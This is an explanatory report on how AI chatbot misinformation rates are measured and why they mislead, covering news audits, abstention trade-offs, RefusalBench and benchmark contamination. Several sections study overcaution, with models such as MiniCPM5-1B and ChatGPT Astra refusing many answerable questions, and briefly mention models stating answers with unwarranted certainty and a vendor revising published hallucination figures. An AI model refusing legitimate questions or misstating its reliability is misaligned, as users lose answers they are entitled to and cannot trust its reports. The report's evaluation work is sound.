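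In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with NPR on another test. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question about each and another that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise. Over the 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average.

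Most of the difference between the 35% misinformation rate in 2025 and the 25% rate in 2026 could come from the choice of chatbots. The 2026 test left out Inflection and Perplexity, which had the two highest rates in 2025. Five of the six chatbots it included have published rates for August 2025, and those average 29%. The false claims and the grading also differed between the two tests.

NPR counted a reply as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. It called replies that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a French magazine that had never published it, then said in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Many readers would have stopped before that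 point. But including muddled replies makes the failure rate higher than the share of replies that simply repeated the falsehood. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

Unlike most audits, the test compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page of results offered only the false story. Search engines failed more often than chatbots left the story entirely unchallenged. The short AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. A chatbot with a substantial misinformation rate may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise skim a page of links.

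### Questions about ordinary news

Other audits have looked beyond false stories to news in general. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a third had serious sourcing problems. A fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, and only this last figure resembles a misinformation rate.

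The broader measure also changes how the products compare. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, twice the rate of any other assistant. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had sourcing faults, including having no sources at all, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for Perplexity and Copilot. Gemini's 76% rate therefore mostly reflects sourcing faults. An example of a factual error, rather than a sourcing fault, is Perplexity's claim that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

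Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit in which six commercial chatbots answered questions drawn from six regional BBC services. On well-formed multiple-choice questions, accuracy was between 88% and 96%. It fell by an average of 16% to 17% when the chatbots had to write their own answers, which is how people normally use them. More than 70% of the errors came from the search. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

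The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% accuracy against about 90% in the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English-language sources sometimes report different facts. In such cases, a chatbot may have read its source correctly and still given an answer that was wrong according to the local report.

Subtle false premises lowered accuracy the most, to between 19% and 70%. The chatbots in the election and propaganda tests rejected false premises far more often, but those premises came from stories that fact-checkers had already investigated. A search won't find a published rebuttal of a small false detail in a question about yesterday's news. The same problem arises when an employee asks how to take "all 20 weeks" of a 16-week leave, since the handbook is unlikely to say that the leave isn't 20 weeks.

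### Comparing the results

The table lists six of the results. The second row, from do Rosario and colleagues' test of commercial RAG products, is the only one that gives a misinformation rate for products answering from a fixed set of documents.

| Task | Denominator | Treatment of abstentions | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that the supplied documents don't answer, 35 open-weight models | Unanswerable questions | Correct | Published March 2026 | 1.2% to 78.3% invented, at each model's best settings |
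| Factual questions, RAG products from OpenAI and Google | All questions | Separate outcome | 2026 | 1.9% and 3.0% wrong |
| Ordinary voting questions in English, six models | All replies | Separate outcome, with hardly any cases | June 2026 | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| False claims in the news, ten chatbots | All replies | Separate outcome, with no cases in 2025 | August 2025 | 35% repeated the claim |
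| False stories spread by three governments, six chatbots | All questions | Failures | July 2026 | About 25% failed to debunk the story |
| Google's AI Overviews | Factual claims | No claims to count | Reported August 2026 | 11% unsupported by the cited sources |

Ranking the rows would mix tests that treat refusals differently. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score in each of the first four rows. It would fail every question in the fifth, because NPR required a direct and accurate answer, and there would be nothing to measure in the sixth.

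The questions differ even more than the scoring. For the first, fourth and fifth rows, evaluators chose questions that were likely to produce errors, and such questions may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot repeats 35% of the false news claims it is asked about, but only 2% of its users' questions involve one. Those errors add 0.7 percentage points to its overall misinformation rate. If another 10% of the questions are about voting rules and it gets 12% of them wrong, they add 1.2 points, so the voting answers would mislead more people despite their much lower error rate.

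The August 2025 row covers products that their makers have since replaced several times, and the first row covers models that were already behind the best ones when Roig published the results. Differences within a row are more informative, because every system in a row answered the same questions under the same grading rule. Even so, a buyer who wants to know how often a particular system will misinform its users has to test that system on those users' questions.

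## What does a low misinformation rate show, and what does it not show?

A low misinformation rate shows that a system gave few false answers to one set of questions, with one corpus, according to one grader. If the questions resemble those that users ask, few users will receive a false answer.

A low misinformation rate can be enough to justify putting a system into use. Suppose an employer draws 1,000 questions at random from last quarter's emails to its personnel department and has the system answer them from the current handbook. The system gives 700 right answers, three wrong ones and 297 abstentions. Its misinformation rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 0.9%, so it meets a limit of 1%. The abstentions do little damage because those employees can still email the department. Before deciding, the employer should read the three wrong answers and check how often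 the department's own replies are wrong. If 1% of them are, employees can trust the system's answers more, since only about 0.4% of those are wrong. This comparison slightly favors the system, because the staff also handle the hard questions on which it abstains.

The same 0.3% misinformation rate would be a weaker argument if the handbook's author had written the questions, or if users had no other source to consult when the system abstained. People also tend to conclude more about the system from this rate than it supports.

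### Systems that hardly ever answer

MiniCPM5-1B is a small, one-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. In an AA-Omniscience listing from about September 2026, Jackson and colleagues gave it the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%.

The listing doesn't give the model's accuracy, but readers can work out a limit. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports an index of −1. If a is the accuracy and h the benchmark's hallucination rate, the misinformation rate is h(1 − a), so

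a − h(1 − a) = −0.01, and therefore a = (h − 0.01)/(1 + h).

If h is exactly 1%, the accuracy is zero. Allowing for rounding in both published figures, accuracy is at most about 1%, and the model gave a right or wrong answer to no more than about 2.5% of the questions. Other models of its size scored between −70 and −89 because they guessed, so abstaining was the better policy. But someone who asked the model 100 such questions could expect about one right answer at most.

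On OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user took the model's low misinformation rate to mean that it was "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". The developers replied that a small model can get a low rate by often refusing to answer, and that people should read the rate together with the answer rate and accuracy.

A strong model can have a low rate too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, which has a hallucination rate of 4%, matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite of many benchmarks. A buyer who saw only the hallucination rates could not tell which of the two models was useful.

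MiniCPM5-1B answered from memory, but RAG systems can also refuse questions they should answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* from 100 questions that leading models had answered correctly from a supplied passage. They used language models to add flaws to the questions or passages, such as an ambiguous name or a contradiction. Some flaws were so slight that a competent model should still answer, while others made an answer impossible. The test has 1,600 items, about a third of them answerable.

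GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused (about 46), but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered (more than 320). Across the models, the two kinds of mistake had a correlation of −0.78, so models that gave fewer unwarranted answers tended to refuse more of the items they should have answered.

How often a cautious system declines answerable questions depends on which questions it is asked. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain was enough to stop GPT-4o from answering any question it should have declined, but the model also abstained on 10% of the answerable ones. RefusalBench's answerable items contain small flaws on purpose, which probably explains much of the difference. A test with only clean questions and obviously missing evidence will underestimate how often a cautious system declines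 answerable questions in use.

How the system abstains also matters. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which the reply directs the user to a reliable source. A reply such as "I could not find this, but the leave policy is on the personnel site" has the same effect on the misinformation rate as a bare refusal, but is much more helpful.

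### Whether a system abstains on the right questions

A low rate could also suggest that a system can detect which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose a handbook system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong when it has to answer them all. The table shows two ways to cut its misinformation rate from 20% to 2%.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
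| Always answers | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Abstains at random | 80 | 20 | 900 | 20% |
| Abstains mostly where it would have erred | 720 | 20 | 260 | 2.7% |

Random abstention that withholds 90% of the wrong answers also withholds 90% of the right ones. A better policy could withhold the same share of wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. The difference between the two shares, 0 percentage points for random abstention and 80 for the better policy, measures how well a system chooses when to abstain. To calculate it, an evaluator has to make the system guess on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. The difference was 35 points when GPT-5 mini followed an instruction to abstain.

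If forcing a guess isn't practical, the evaluator can compare abstention rates on questions that the documents can and cannot answer. Park and Lee (2024) did so in *Toward Robust RALMs* with several small, now old models. When the retrieved documents lacked the answer, Google's Gemma replied "unanswerable" to 52% of the questions and Meta's Llama 2 to only 3%. But Gemma also gave that reply to 29% of the questions that the documents did answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2. Some of Gemma's success therefore came from abstaining more often in general.

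Recent models show the same problem. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic and gave eight models two versions of each, one with the right answer and one with another wrong answer in its place. In the second version, the only correct choice was "I abstain from answering". The models had no documents to consult.

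The table covers four of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers are estimates from the published accuracy and abstention figures.

| Model | Right, with a valid option | Wrong, with a valid option | Abstained, with a valid option | Abstained, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
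| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Astra was the most accurate of the eight models when it chose an answer, and its misinformation rate was only about 3% when a valid option was present. But it abstained on 63% of those questions, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got far more of them right. When the right option was missing, Astra's abstention rate rose by 11 points to 74%, so it picked a false option 26% of the time. The average rise across the eight models was 5 points, whereas a model that abstained exactly when no option was right would have gone from 0% to 100%.

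A model may be more likely to settle for the closest option when it chooses from a list, so these figures could overstate the problem for systems that write their own answers. Even so, nobody could have predicted Astra's 26% from its 3%.

### Errors that the test shares with the corpus

A test can't detect outdated handbook pages if its reference answers come from the same handbook. If outdated pages affect 3% of staff questions and the system reproduces them faithfully, the test might show wrong answers to 1% of questions while staff receive false answers to 4%. Making the system more faithful to the handbook could lower the 1% but not the other 3%.

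Someone who knows the current policy can look for hidden errors by checking a random sample of the answers marked right. If a sample of 300 contains no false answers, then probably no more than about 1% of all the answers marked right are false.

A model can also share a misconception with the people or models that wrote the test, in which case the test counts a false answer as correct. The four language models that wrote and vetted the items in RefusalBench were also among the models tested. Muhamed and colleagues kept an item only if all four approved it, but they acknowledge that a unanimous vote can't catch a blind spot that all four share. A human expert audited 180 items from each of the project's two test sets and accepted 93% of one sample and 88% of the other. Wilcox and colleagues had no expert check any of their Arctic questions and don't know how many are faulty.

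### How much harm the wrong answers do

A misinformation rate counts every wrong answer equally. Suppose two assistants for hospital staff each answer 1,000 questions. Assistant A gives 20 wrong answers, all about clinic dates, and each wastes an hour of someone's time. Assistant B gives five wrong answers, four about clinic dates and one that states a dose ten times too high. B has a quarter of A's misinformation rate, but the hospital should prefer A.

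An evaluator can sort the questions into kinds and estimate the expected harm per question as

H = Σ sₖ × eₖ × hₖ,

where sₖ is the share of questions of kind k, eₖ is the misinformation rate on them and hₖ is the average harm that a wrong answer does. The harm figures will be rough, but even a factor of a thousand between a wrong date and a wrong dose is enough to show which errors matter.

Questions where a wrong answer is dangerous are often rare, so an overall test contains too few of them to measure their error rate precisely. If 20 of the 1,000 hospital questions concern doses and an assistant gets all 20 right, its true error rate on doses could still be as high as 14%.

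Harm also depends on whether people act on the answer. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and users catch 60% of those errors. They then act on wrong answers in 0.8% of all cases. If a new version halves the error rate to 1%, but users trust it more and catch only 10% of the errors, they act on wrong answers in 0.9% of cases, slightly more than before. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones by watching how often staff check an answer before using it.

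### What the system had grounds to assert

A misinformation rate is poor evidence of honesty because the grader compares each answer with the facts rather than with the evidence the system had. Artificial Analysis, however, calls MiniCPM5-1B's preference for abstaining over guessing "the more honest posture".

If the search misses the page on parental leave and the system guesses "16 weeks", the answer counts as right if that happens to be correct. An accurate report of an outdated page counts as wrong, even though an evaluator interested in honesty would judge the guess more harshly.

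The misinformation rate also doesn't measure how confidently a system states its answers. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models for their confidence, the models gave the highest possible rating to more than 73% of the responses, although only 40% to 69% were correct. Two systems can have the same misinformation rate even if one marks its doubtful answers, so that users know when to check, and the other states everything as certain.

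Answers can also mislead by leaving things out. If the grader labels "You can take 16 weeks" partly right because it doesn't mention that full pay ends after ten weeks, the answer doesn't count toward the misinformation rate. A low rate therefore doesn't show that such answers are rare.

Even an abstention can leave a user with a false belief. RefusalBench requires a model to give its reason for refusing. When a question rested on a false premise, such as a company division that doesn't exist, models on average identified the premise as false in 53% of cases and replied that information was missing in 40%. An employee who asks about the "sabbatical scheme" and is told that the handbook gives no details may go on believing that the scheme exists.

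### New users, documents and model versions

A misinformation rate is an average over the questions in the test, so it changes when the mix of questions changes. If the employer opens the handbook system to managers, the managers may ask more about dismissal and less about the dress code. An evaluator who has a separate rate for each subject can recalculate the average for the managers' mix of questions, but only for subjects that the original test covered.

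New documents can change the rate even if the questions stay the same, because they alter how often the system has sufficient, missing or misleading context. They can also make the model's task harder. On RefusalBench's single-passage items, Claude Sonnet 4 refused and gave the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have refused. On a companion set with several documents per question, it did so in 36.1%, and the best model reached 47.4%. Part of the drop could come from models giving the wrong reason for refusing, but they also answered more often when they should have refused. When information was missing, they answered in about 12% of single-passage cases and 57% of multi-document cases, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of models.

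A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate rose from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-2B, which is later and larger than MiniCPM5-1B, is a more extreme case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions and answered 8% of all the questions correctly. Its index of −12 implies that it answered about 20% wrongly, compared with about 1% for the 1B version. Size may not be the cause, because the 2B version reasons before answering and the 1B version in the listing doesn't. An operator who upgrades the model should run the test again before switching users to it.

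A model's score can change because the test changed, even if the model did not. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. Comparing a score from September with one from November would wrongly suggest that those models had become worse.

Keeping the same questions for years creates a different problem, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound for this. Let Δ be the largest gap that opens up between a model's true score on current questions and its true score on the original ones. For a fixed test of n questions, the chance that the measured score is ever off by more than ε is at most

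2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²), provided that ε is larger than Δ.

With 1,000 questions and no such gap, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than 5 percentage points is at most 1.3%. If the gap Δ is 3 points, that bound rises to 90%, which is too high to be useful. Using new questions for each round of testing removes Δ from the formula.

Evaluators can look for memorisation by keeping some questions secret. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so the models had apparently gained little from some questions being public. An employer can do the same by withholding part of its question set from whoever tunes the system.

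### Figures to publish with the rate

Readers can learn little from a rate reported on its own, as OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the model's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% after publication, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. A difference of a few points is large relative to a rate of 4.2%.

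Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's technical documentation did not include the number of test items. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 6% with 500 items, and from 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000. The announcement said the reported scores were the best the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so people using the ordinary product may get a different rate.

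A published misinformation rate is much easier to interpret if the report also includes:

- the numbers of right, partly right and wrong answers and of abstentions
- the same counts for questions that the corpus can and cannot answer, and for any subject where errors are costly
- how many of the wrong answers could cause serious harm
- where the questions came from, how many there were and the confidence interval
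- the date of the corpus, and who checked the reference answers against the outside world
- the grading instructions and the grader's sensitivity and specificity
- the model version, search settings, reasoning effort and any instruction about abstaining
- any later correction to the figures, with the reason for it

The table applies the first three items to two invented systems. Both answered the same 1,000 staff questions, 900 of which had answers in the handbook, and both have a misinformation rate of 2%.

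| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 38% |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 60% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Abstentions on the 900 answerable questions | 12 | 501 |
| Wrong answers to the 900 answerable questions | 8 | 19 |
| Wrong answers to the 100 unanswerable questions | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong answers that could cost someone pay or a job | 3 | 11 |

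System A is better for this employer. It gives more than twice as many right answers for the same number of wrong ones, and fewer of its errors are serious.

Another employer has a thinner handbook, which lacks the answers to 30% of its staff's questions. If each system performed as before on answerable and unanswerable questions, A's misinformation rate would rise to 4.2%, because it often answers when the handbook doesn't contain the answer, and B's would fall to 1.8%. With a limit of 3% on false answers, this employer would have to choose B, even though B would answer only 30% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for A.
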